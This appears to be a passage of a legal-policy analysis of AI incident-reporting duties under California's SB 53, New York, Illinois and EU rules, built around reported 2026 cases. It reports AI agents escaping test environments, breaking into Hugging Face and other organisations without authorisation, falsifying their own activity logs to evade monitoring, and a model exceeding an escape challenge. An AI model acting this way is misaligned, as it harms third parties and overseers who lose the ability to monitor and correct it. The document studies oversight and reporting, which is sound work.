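John Lindsay of OpenAI spoke at a California Assembly hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, he said the company had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its own customers' data, and no evidence of "broad" access to the data of Hugging Face's customers. His statement does not rule out narrower access, which could matter under EU law.

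### The three categories that require harm

SB 53's categories for weight theft and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, so neither applies. Neither would apply even if the agents had opened files containing model weights on Hugging Face's servers.

It also makes no difference whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in the legal sense. Lindsay told the hearing that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings. He said the relevant factors include whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it. He would not classify the intrusion until OpenAI had finished investigating.

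The category for harm from a catastrophic risk is slightly harder to rule out. On the high reading, which requires harm at the planning threshold, it doesn't apply, because the intrusions caused far less harm than that.

The low reading covers any harm from an event that could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe. The intrusion meets part of this test because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that no human had directed the attack. Hugging Face also bore some costs in investigating the breach and securing its systems.

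The parties would then dispute whether such an attack could foreseeably have caused more than $1 billion in damage. California could argue that many companies use models from Hugging Face, so an agent that tampered with a popular model might damage thousands of businesses at once. OpenAI could reply that its agents were looking for help with a test and did no such tampering. The low reading is also the weaker interpretation of the statute, so this category is a poor basis for saying that OpenAI had to report.

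### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception category requires no harm, but Arnold and Llerena doubted whether the intrusion met its other conditions. They wrote in July, when little was public beyond the two companies' statements.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

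SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the deception category and covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. KQED therefore goes too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, measured hacking skills in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to produce one.

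A test that Anthropic ran on an early version of its Mythos model fits the exclusion better. According to KQED, a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. Anthropic would not have had to report the escape, even if it involved deception, because the researcher had asked the model to escape. But Mythos then went further than the challenge required, and the exclusion is less likely to cover those extra steps.

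Arnold and Llerena doubted most whether the intrusion met the condition of materially increasing catastrophic risk. A model that can hack by itself is more dangerous, but so is almost any model that becomes more capable. Because the intrusion caused no injuries and little financial loss, they saw only a distant connection between it and the mass harm described in the statute.

This argument gives too much weight to how little harm occurred. If a burglar opens a bank vault and leaves with $20, the bank has still learned that its vault is insecure. Similarly, the intrusion could show that a catastrophe was more likely than people had thought, even though Hugging Face lost little. But Arnold and Llerena are right that "materially" must exclude something, because otherwise almost any deception by a more capable model would be reportable.

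### What Cal OES said

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal for critical safety incidents. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but he didn't say that any company had filed a report. He had already told the committee that the summer's incidents became known through voluntary public disclosures, not through a legal duty to report.

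Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow mentioned deception. Bauer-Kahan said a report required the death or injury of 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage. She had earlier told the AI companies' witnesses that a loss of control would have to be capable of causing harm on that scale. When Snow said OpenAI had not met the threshold, he referred to her remarks and did not correct them.

But 50 casualties or $1 billion is the threshold for planning. A loss of control is reportable if it injures one person, and deception can be reportable even if it injures nobody. Nobody was injured in this case, so the confusion doesn't affect the loss-of-control category. But Snow's answer didn't address deception, the category most likely to apply. Cal OES may have considered it privately, but did not explain at the hearing why it didn't apply.

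Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is correct, since the law lists only four kinds of incident, but it doesn't explain why the list excludes an attack that AI agents carried out on another company without human direction.

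Much of the press accepted that the law didn't apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the intrusion fell outside the disclosure rules then in force. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models that are still being trained or evaluated.

Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She probably meant the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, because she later mentioned a spending threshold separately from deaths and damage. Mission Local, however, took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident.

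If so, her claim is questionable, because the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that already met those thresholds. Her claim would also help OpenAI only if the company was still below the thresholds in July 2026, which is very unlikely.

### Do the falsified logs change the answer?

On August 26, more than two weeks after the hearing, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, published the results of an investigation OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, about 700 agents had joined the attack, and agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

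The logs provide the evidence of concealment that Arnold and Llerena lacked in July. Developers use activity logs to see what their agents have done, so a false entry can keep them from noticing a forbidden shortcut. An agent does not need to falsify the log just to take the shortcut. Falsifying it fits the statute's description of deceptive techniques that subvert monitoring. It is also easier to prove than an agent's intentions, because investigators can compare the false entry with what the agent did.

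OpenAI could argue that the agents were not trying to deceive the company. If they falsified the logs to get a better score from an automated grader, they might have been cheating on the test rather than evading OpenAI's safety controls. This distinction is weak, because OpenAI relies on the grader to learn what its models can do. But the words "controls or monitoring" could refer only to the means a developer uses to restrain and supervise a model.

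Another possible defense is that some of the entries were mistakes. Language models often describe their own work inaccurately, and a wrong entry isn't necessarily deceptive. This defense would be hard to maintain if many agents made false entries that all concealed forbidden actions, but more plausible if the errors were scattered and served no purpose.

Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the intrusion must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. California could argue that an agent that can attack a company and hide its actions is more dangerous than one that can only attack. Snow also told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. This suggests a developer can see warning signs and still fail to protect outsiders.

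SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so dangerous tests count too, even though OpenAI could argue that the intrusion reveals little about the risk from normal use. Lindsay said the intrusion happened because of an unusual combination of conditions, including reduced safeguards and a highly persistent model available only inside the company.

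OpenAI might also rely on the vagueness of "increased", since it had already seen similar behavior in its own agents. It would then benefit from having had more warning.

Falsifying the logs was probably deception that subverted OpenAI's monitoring, and the exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply. It is uncertain whether the intrusion demonstrated enough additional risk, but the case that it did is at least as strong as the case against. OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report the intrusion, despite what Cal OES said.

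The published evidence is also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. If agents deceived OpenAI in May, that could itself have been a critical safety incident, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

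The deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the deception. Developers generally have 15 days to report, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If that period began with OpenAI's announcement on July 21, a report would have been due by August 5, before the hearing. But if OpenAI discovered the false entries later, it could argue that the 15 days began only then, because without the deception there was no critical safety incident to discover.

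California might have learned very little from a report. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than the date of the incident and a short summary, and OpenAI's public statements already contained more. Bauer-Kahan likewise thought the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. A legal duty to report matters more when a company would rather not disclose an incident.

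### Was the intrusion a serious incident in the EU?

Under EU law, OpenAI could first object that the Act does not cover unreleased models, a point lawyers disagree on. But only one of the two models OpenAI named was unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily claim the exemption for it, even though its safeguards were switched off for the test.

The table compares what is publicly known about the intrusion with the four harms in Article 3(49), and then with the additional category in the Code.

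| Possible reason to report | What is known | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No injuries | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face stopped the attack, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure | No |
| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | The agents used stolen credentials, and OpenAI found no evidence of broad access to customer data | Only if the agents unlawfully accessed personal data protected by EU law |
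| Serious harm to property or the environment | Hugging Face had to respond to the breach, but there are no reports of lasting damage | Probably not |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code only) | The agents broke into another company's live systems | Yes, on the broad reading of the Code |

Under the Act itself, the most plausible reason the intrusions had to be reported is that the agents may have accessed personal data. Even if they saw the data of only a few customers, that access might have infringed data protection law. The Act sets no minimum scale for such infringements, and the draft guidance that would limit reports to large-scale ones doesn't formally apply here. OpenAI would have needed to find out whose data the agents had seen before it could be confident it had nothing to report.

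The Code matters more because OpenAI has signed it. The attack seems serious, however quickly Hugging Face stopped it, because it hit the live systems of a platform that many other companies use. The broad reading of the cybersecurity category seems right, and under that reading OpenAI should have told the AI Office about the attack even if it caused none of the Act's four harms.

This makes the intrusion easier to classify in the EU than in California. The Code's cybersecurity category does not require deception, so the falsified logs would be relevant to the investigation but not to whether OpenAI had to report. Nobody would need to decide how much the intrusion had increased the risk of a catastrophe, either.

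According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. Those bodies could include the AI Office, although communicating with it would not necessarily count as filing a formal incident report.

The European Commission gained full enforcement powers over AI companies on August 2, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's*. OpenAI's initial report may have been due before August 2, since the Code's shortest deadline is two days.

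The AI Office made its first formal requests for information three days after METR's findings, but the timing alone doesn't show that the intrusion prompted the requests.

### The other intrusions

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs from its own tests and found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that Claude had not escaped from its test environment. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although Claude's instructions said there was none. The organizations also had names very similar to those in the test.

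Nothing in Guru's account suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic, so these intrusions probably fall outside SB 53's deception category. For the victims, the intrusions were much like the attack on Hugging Face, because another company's AI entered their systems without permission. Anthropic has also signed the Code, and on the broad reading it might have to report the intrusions for the same reason as OpenAI. In California, the two companies' duties could differ depending on whether their models deceived them, even if the models did the same thing to outsiders.

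Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, apparently meaning that it was trained with less computing power than SB 53's threshold. All four of the law's categories of critical safety incident concern frontier models, so Anthropic would not have had to report that model's intrusion as one even if it had injured somebody.

Another weakness of reporting duties is that a company can report only what it notices. Anthropic found the three intrusions in a review prompted by another company's announcement.

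Meta disclosed a similar intrusion within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web. Snow included Meta among the companies whose AI had gained unauthorized access to real businesses' live systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Meta's intrusion or Anthropic's.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so its reporting duties in the EU could be different. OpenAI and Anthropic might have to tell the AI Office about intrusions that Meta could lawfully leave unreported.

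On September 4, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, when autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Here the victim was plainly in the EU, but the hijacking would still have to count as a serious incident to be reportable. It could qualify under the Act if it damaged the site beyond repair or exposed visitors' personal data. Otherwise, a duty to report would again depend on the Code's cybersecurity category. The public did not learn of the hijacking for months, so it would also matter when OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

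OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 or the Code to report a less serious incident, in which a model escaped without attacking anyone. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it had paused another unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing software. OpenAI had lost control of the model in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 would require an injury or a specific kind of deception. Under the Code, a post on a public website is probably not a cybersecurity breach.

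### Official investigations

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records about the intrusion but had received little by early September, according to Mission Local. In California, the Assembly's privacy committee scheduled a hearing for October 27 to review SB 53's results (California State Assembly, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, 2026). On October 28, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that lawmakers had questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing.

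In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, noted that models had gained unauthorized access to outside databases and predicted that such incidents would become more frequent. It said that one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and it is the investigation most likely to clarify the reporting duty. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, so Snow's statement that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" does not necessarily settle the question. If Bonta concluded that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion and sued the company, a judge could decide whether falsified logs count as deception and how much additional risk they must demonstrate.

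## What must a developer do to comply with both sets of definitions?

OpenAI may have discovered its agents' false log entries weeks after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, and its reporting deadline in California could depend on which discovery started it. A developer therefore needs to know both which events it must report and what starts each deadline. It also needs a process for events it doesn't have to report, because many of them still have legal consequences.

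### When does each deadline start?

The table gives the time allowed for a first report. New York's and Illinois's deadlines will apply from January 1, 2027.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
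| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| All three states | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU, Article 73 | Establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Immediately, and within 15 days of awareness at most (10 for a death; two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption) | Normally a national market surveillance authority |
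| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the incident | Two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other listed harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The date from which a reporting deadline runs can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a company has good reason to suspect an incident on day 1 and proves it on day 30. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by day 4. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 30 and had until day 45 to report it.

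New York's negotiations somewhat support that argument. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won a shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test. However, the California Legislature wrote only "discovering the critical safety incident". A court could decide that a company discovers an incident when it has convincing evidence, well before its investigators finish. A cautious company would therefore count the 15 days from when it has that evidence.

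The 24-hour warning is separate from the incident report. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that developers who warn the police must still report to New York's new office within 72 hours. California's provision has nearly the same wording, so a developer should probably both give the warning and file the report there too.

New York and Illinois use "discovers" as the trigger for the 24-hour urgent warning, but a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour deadline for the ordinary report. If "discovers" meant "proves", a developer could owe the ordinary report before the urgent warning. That would make little sense, which is a good reason to read "discovers" more broadly in all three states.

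Under Article 73, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. If an employer learned of a serious incident and took ten days to tell the provider, the provider might have only five days left. The provider could still meet the deadline by submitting an incomplete first report, which the Act allows (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

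The Code's deadlines also start once the provider knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Providers that haven't signed the Code need only report "without undue delay".

The Code also requires much more after the first report. As act legal explains, a signatory must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the American states, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. If it reported one injured patient and later learned of 40, none of the three laws clearly requires it to correct the number. New York could close this gap, because its office can consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information".

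### An invented attack with stolen weights

Suppose that in spring 2027 a thief copies the weights of a frontier model. The developer is a large company in San Francisco that has signed the Code and offers the model in New York, Illinois and the EU. Criminals use the copy to attack a hospital network in Germany and shut down its patient records. Their malware also reaches a clinic in California through a shared software supplier. A drug pump at the clinic fails, and a patient spends a week in hospital.

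The developer discovers the theft on day 0. On day 11, German investigators show it evidence that the attackers used its model. On day 14, the clinic tells it about the patient, and the same malware is the likely cause. Investigators confirm this on day 28.

| Day | What is due | Who receives it | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First report on the theft, on the broad reading of the Code | AI Office | Who has the weights, and whether anyone has used them |
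| 13 | First report on the hospital disruption, if it is serious and irreversible | AI Office | Whether the hospitals can restore their records |
| 15 | Urgent warning, if the attack still endangers patients | Police or another suitable authority | Which hospitals the attackers will reach next |
| 16 | First report on the attack as a cybersecurity breach, on the broad reading | AI Office | Whether the malware injured the patient in California |
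| 17 | Incident reports | New York's office; the Illinois agency and Attorney General | Whether the malware injured the patient |
| 29 | Incident report, counting from day 14 | Cal OES | How many other patients the attack injured |
| 29 | First report on the patient's injury, if harm outside the EU counts | AI Office | How many other patients the attack injured |
| 33 | Four-week update on the theft | AI Office | Whether other criminals have copies of the weights |
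| 43 | Latest date for California's report, if discovery means proof | Cal OES | Whether other criminals have copies of the weights |

The AI Office could learn of the theft more than a week before the company has to report it to any American authority. Cal OES might be the last to receive a report, even though the company and the injured patient are both in California.

The company must report to New York and Illinois because their definitions don't depend on where the victim is. New York requires only that the company offer the model there, and the Illinois reporting section doesn't require even that. For the same reason, an injury to a patient in Germany could have started all three states' deadlines. Without an injury, the shutdown of the German records would not have started them unless it counted as harm from a catastrophic risk.

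The two-day deadline is hard to apply because it may still be unclear on day 13 whether the damage is permanent. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 calls for an initial report despite that uncertainty, and Latham & Watkins suggests that companies also subject to Article 55 may use the guidance as a reference. Reporting on day 13 is therefore safer, and the same report could cover the cybersecurity breach, for which a report is due on day 16.

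Article 73 itself doesn't apply, because the developer supplied no high-risk system to the hospitals or the clinic.

### Why one severity scale is not enough

Severity alone doesn't determine which events a developer must report under California's law. The developer therefore can't rely on many companies' practice of rating incidents on a single scale and notifying an authority about everything above a certain level.

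Suppose a developer has two incidents. In one, a model evades its operator's control and a robot bruises a technician. In the other, a thief copies the weights of a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Any sensible severity scale would rank the theft above the bruise, but California requires a report only on the bruise. No cut-off on that scale can give the right answer for both, because one low enough to include the bruise would also include the theft.

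The company could set a very low cut-off and report everything. The laws allow this, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. But officials can share reports with other government bodies, and a company may not want to describe its security weaknesses to more people than necessary. Officials could also miss a serious report among many trivial ones.

The two duties also require different information. To plan, a safety team has to estimate how much harm a similar event could cause and how likely that is. To decide whether to report, the company has to establish what happened, how its model was involved and who was hurt. It should therefore rate actual and potential harm separately. The bruise would score low for actual harm, and also low for potential harm unless the same failure could kill many people. The theft would score zero for actual harm and very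 high for potential harm.

### A triage order for both duties

A developer could handle each event in this order:

1. Record the event, even if it harmed nobody. Note when staff first suspected it, when they learned of any harm and when they confirmed the cause, because each of these dates could start a different deadline.
2. Check whether anyone is in immediate danger, since the 24-hour warning is usually the first deadline.
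3. Test the event against each reporting definition separately, beginning with the shortest deadline.
4. File what is known by each deadline and state what is missing.
5. Give the record to the people who assess catastrophic and systemic risk, whether or not the event was reportable.
6. Repeat the tests when new facts emerge.

The last step is easy to forget. In the invented attack, the developer could correctly decide on day 0 that the theft was not reportable in any American state. If it then closed the file, it might not connect the theft with the patient's injury two weeks later, and so miss the deadlines in New York and Illinois. The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least five years, which is a sensible minimum for events that may become reportable later.

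Latham & Watkins recommends that companies subject to both Article 73 and Article 55 align their reporting processes where possible. These processes can share much of the work of collecting facts and preserving evidence. But companies have to decide whether to report under each law separately, because an incident that falls outside one definition may still meet another.

An event that isn't reportable can still lead to a public change in the developer's plans. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If a theft of model weights leads the developer to materially change the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public might then learn that the developer had tightened its security, but not that the weights had been stolen.

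### What did developers count as an incident?

Before SB 53 took effect, the leading developers' published policies were mostly about dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and identified nine common elements, which did not include incident reporting. Nine of the 12 companies had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

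In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at several developers and found no information on any at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Three of these companies had related policies, but they covered different things.

Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than those in the company's ASL-2 safety standard. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Both policies depended on what a model could do, so a dangerous new model could have triggered them before anything went wrong, but a theft or an injury would not have.

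OpenAI told the institute that it had incident-response plans with thresholds for escalating a problem inside the company. As an example, it described withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. SB 53 would not require a report on a flattering chatbot, so OpenAI's idea of an incident was broader than the law's in at least this respect. A company can reasonably use a broad definition internally if it also tests each event against the legal definitions.

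These comparisons don't show what the companies do now. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so their current frameworks should cover these incidents in some form.

### Legal effects of events below the reporting threshold

Suppose a model hides its actions from monitoring software during ordinary work inside a company. Nobody suffers harm, and the company concludes that the event doesn't demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The company then has no incident to report in California, but four other parts of SB 53 could still apply.

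A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts both these summaries and incident reports. If the hidden actions led the developer to reassess the risk, its next summary should reflect the change.

The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Only New York requires its office to agree to a different schedule, so under California's law a developer could choose a longer interval and defend it as reasonable. Cal OES could then learn about a dangerous pattern many months after the developer did.

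A large developer must comply with its own framework, including the part on identifying and responding to incidents. If the company promises in its framework to investigate every attempt to evade monitoring, it breaks the law by ignoring one, even though the attempt itself was not reportable. A company could therefore make a voluntary promise to report near misses enforceable by putting it in the framework, but this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave such promises out.

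**Misleading statements.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. After the hidden actions, the company should not tell customers that its models have never evaded monitoring. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A spokesperson who didn't know about the event might have acted in good faith, but the company would find it harder to show that the statement was reasonable if its safety team had known for months.

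SB 53's whistleblower protections cover certain employees who disclose a danger, even before any incident has occurred. They need only reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. A security engineer who believed that stolen weights created such a danger could tell the state's Attorney General, even if the company had nothing to report.

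The list of recipients to whom these employees can make a protected disclosure under this provision includes the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not Cal OES. An engineer who sent the same information only to the incident portal might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by including the agency that receives incident reports in its list. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there would also depend on more general laws.

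In California and Illinois, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' disclosures. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers and directors could therefore learn about a dangerous event that the developer didn't have to report to any authority, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about it.

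### Can a developer benefit from not looking?

A developer that rarely checks its logs will discover fewer incidents, and California's deadline starts only on discovery. Anthropic, for example, found its models' intrusions only when another company's disclosure prompted a review. That review was voluntary, and a company that feared the consequences might not conduct one.

Developers have their own reasons to look for some incidents. A company wants to catch anyone who steals a model that was expensive to train. It has less to gain from finding out that its model harmed a stranger, especially if nobody else has connected the harm to the model.

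New York's and Illinois's reasonable-belief test stops a company with strong evidence from delaying its report by leaving the investigation unfinished. But the test depends on the company knowing facts that support the belief, so it does little about a company that collects no evidence.

A duty to monitor deals more directly with a company that avoids learning about incidents. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources and to give users and other companies a way to report them. Article 73 also counts time from when the deployer becomes aware of an incident, where applicable, so a provider can't always delay the reporting deadline by avoiding news from its customers.

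California relies mainly on the framework. A large developer that promises to review its agents' logs every week and then stops violates SB 53, even if the logs contain no incident. But the developer decides what to promise, and SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" identifying incidents, which a vague paragraph might satisfy. The law published by the New York State Senate requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same task, so a vague paragraph is less likely to be enough.

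From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to assess whether large developers have complied with the framework requirements. The auditors' reports must include a detailed assessment of internal controls. An auditor could notice that nobody had reviewed the logs, but the audit would mostly check whether the company had kept its own commitments.

Employees and members of the public can also expose a company that doesn't look for incidents. Cal OES accepts incident reports from the public, so a hospital that traced an injury to a frontier model could file one before the developer did. The developer might then have to explain why an outsider found the incident first. This pressure is weaker than a duty to monitor, because Cal OES is free to ignore public reports.

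Smaller frontier developers have the weakest incentive to look for incidents, because SB 53 doesn't require them to publish a framework explaining how they would discover one.

### Whom can the authorities fine, and how much?

Like California's, the New York and Illinois penalty clauses for failing to report an incident cover only large frontier developers.

California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. If a company failed to report an incident to any of the three states, and each state treated this as a single first violation, the company would owe at most $3 million in total.

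California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million minimum for a large developer. The largest developers earn far more, so the fine alone gives them little reason to report an embarrassing incident, though the publicity of a lawsuit might worry them more.

The same maximums apply when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited misleading statement. A company that hides an incident could commit several violations, for example by failing to report it, ignoring its framework's response procedure and telling the public that nothing happened.

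The EU's fines can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. Misreading the Code's unclear cybersecurity category could therefore be expensive, so a signatory has good reason to report a theft of weights even if it thinks the narrow reading is correct.

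### Federal rules in place of state reports

Congress or a federal agency could create an incident-reporting rule for AI developers. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting section. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

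Cal OES first adopts a regulation that designates the federal standard. The developer then declares that it intends to comply with the state's reporting section by meeting that standard. California treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the standard, until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

A developer that chooses to comply this way and fails to meet a federal requirement violates California's law. This matters most for guidance, which is usually voluntary. If Cal OES designated a federal guidance document, a developer could make the document's recommendations binding on itself by filing the declaration.

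The federal standard doesn't have to require a report to California, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from developers that use this route. New York prevents this by requiring developers to send its office copies of their federal reports when they file them. Illinois doesn't require copies, but its route is harder to use because the federal standard must also require equivalent independent audits. Complying with the federal standard can replace complying with the whole Illinois Act, but in California and New York it replaces only the incident-reporting requirements.

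The different definitions of severe harm could make it hard to judge whether a federal reporting rule is equivalent to SB 53's. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report every theft of model weights within 72 hours but didn't mention models that deceive their developers. It would be stricter than SB 53 on theft and weaker on deception. SB 53 doesn't specify whether Cal OES should compare the rules as a whole or category by category. If Cal OES compared them as a whole and accepted the federal rule, a developer could lawfully not report a deception incident that California's definition covers.

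## Should near misses be reportable?

A developer that discovers a theft of its model weights doesn't have to tell California, New York or Illinois if the theft caused no harm. Two earlier bills would probably have required a report, and the Hugging Face intrusion has prompted several proposals to widen SB 53's list of reportable incidents. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so an authority that hears about them can learn without waiting for a disaster. But it is hard to write a reporting rule that covers the informative near misses without covering every odd thing a model does.

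### Triggers based on increased risk

SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of these ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- somebody steals, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
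- somebody uses the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a very similar list but a different condition. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An incident can be evidence of a risk without adding to it. Suppose a model leaves its test environment and a monitoring program stops it within a minute. The public is in no more danger than before, so a developer could argue that the escape didn't increase the risk. But the escape is good evidence that the test environment was weaker than people thought, which is the kind of evidence New York's wording required. The drafters may not have intended this difference, and a court might have read the two bills the same way.

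Neither bill required an injury or a deceptive model before a developer had to report a theft of weights. They also set no minimum for the increase in risk, whereas SB 53's deception category requires a material increase. But both bills share a weakness with that category, because a developer has to judge how an incident affects the risk of a catastrophe before it knows whether to report. A developer that didn't want to report could always say that nobody had demonstrated an increase.

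### Would SB 1047 have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right that the intrusion fits the list. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, so they were not acting at a user's request. They also escaped an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them offline, which looks like a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could reply that its testers had asked the agents to hack, but the testers had not asked them to hack a real company.

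It is harder to tell whether the attack met the condition of increased risk. SB 1047's critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model's autonomous crimes. OpenAI could argue that the danger ended when the attack did. California could answer that a model able and inclined to attack a third party makes such harm more likely, especially if the company keeps using it. California's argument seems better, but it is too uncertain to say that the attack "would have been covered".

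The state might not have learned much from a report in July, because OpenAI published its own account within days of tracing the attack, at about the time a 72-hour report would have been due. The bill could have made more difference in May. If the irregular activity OpenAI detected that month involved a critical failure of controls, the state might have heard about it two months before the attack.

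SB 1047 would also have required outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy think tank, told Mission Local that audits and a duty to take additional measures could have helped prevent such incidents. His claim concerns the bill's planning duties, so it could be true even if the reporting trigger had failed.

### Reporting what an authority doesn't already know

Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, under which developers should report the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. At a minimum, they would include model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is harmed. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) fit this approach because they link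 incident reports to the government's ability to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge".

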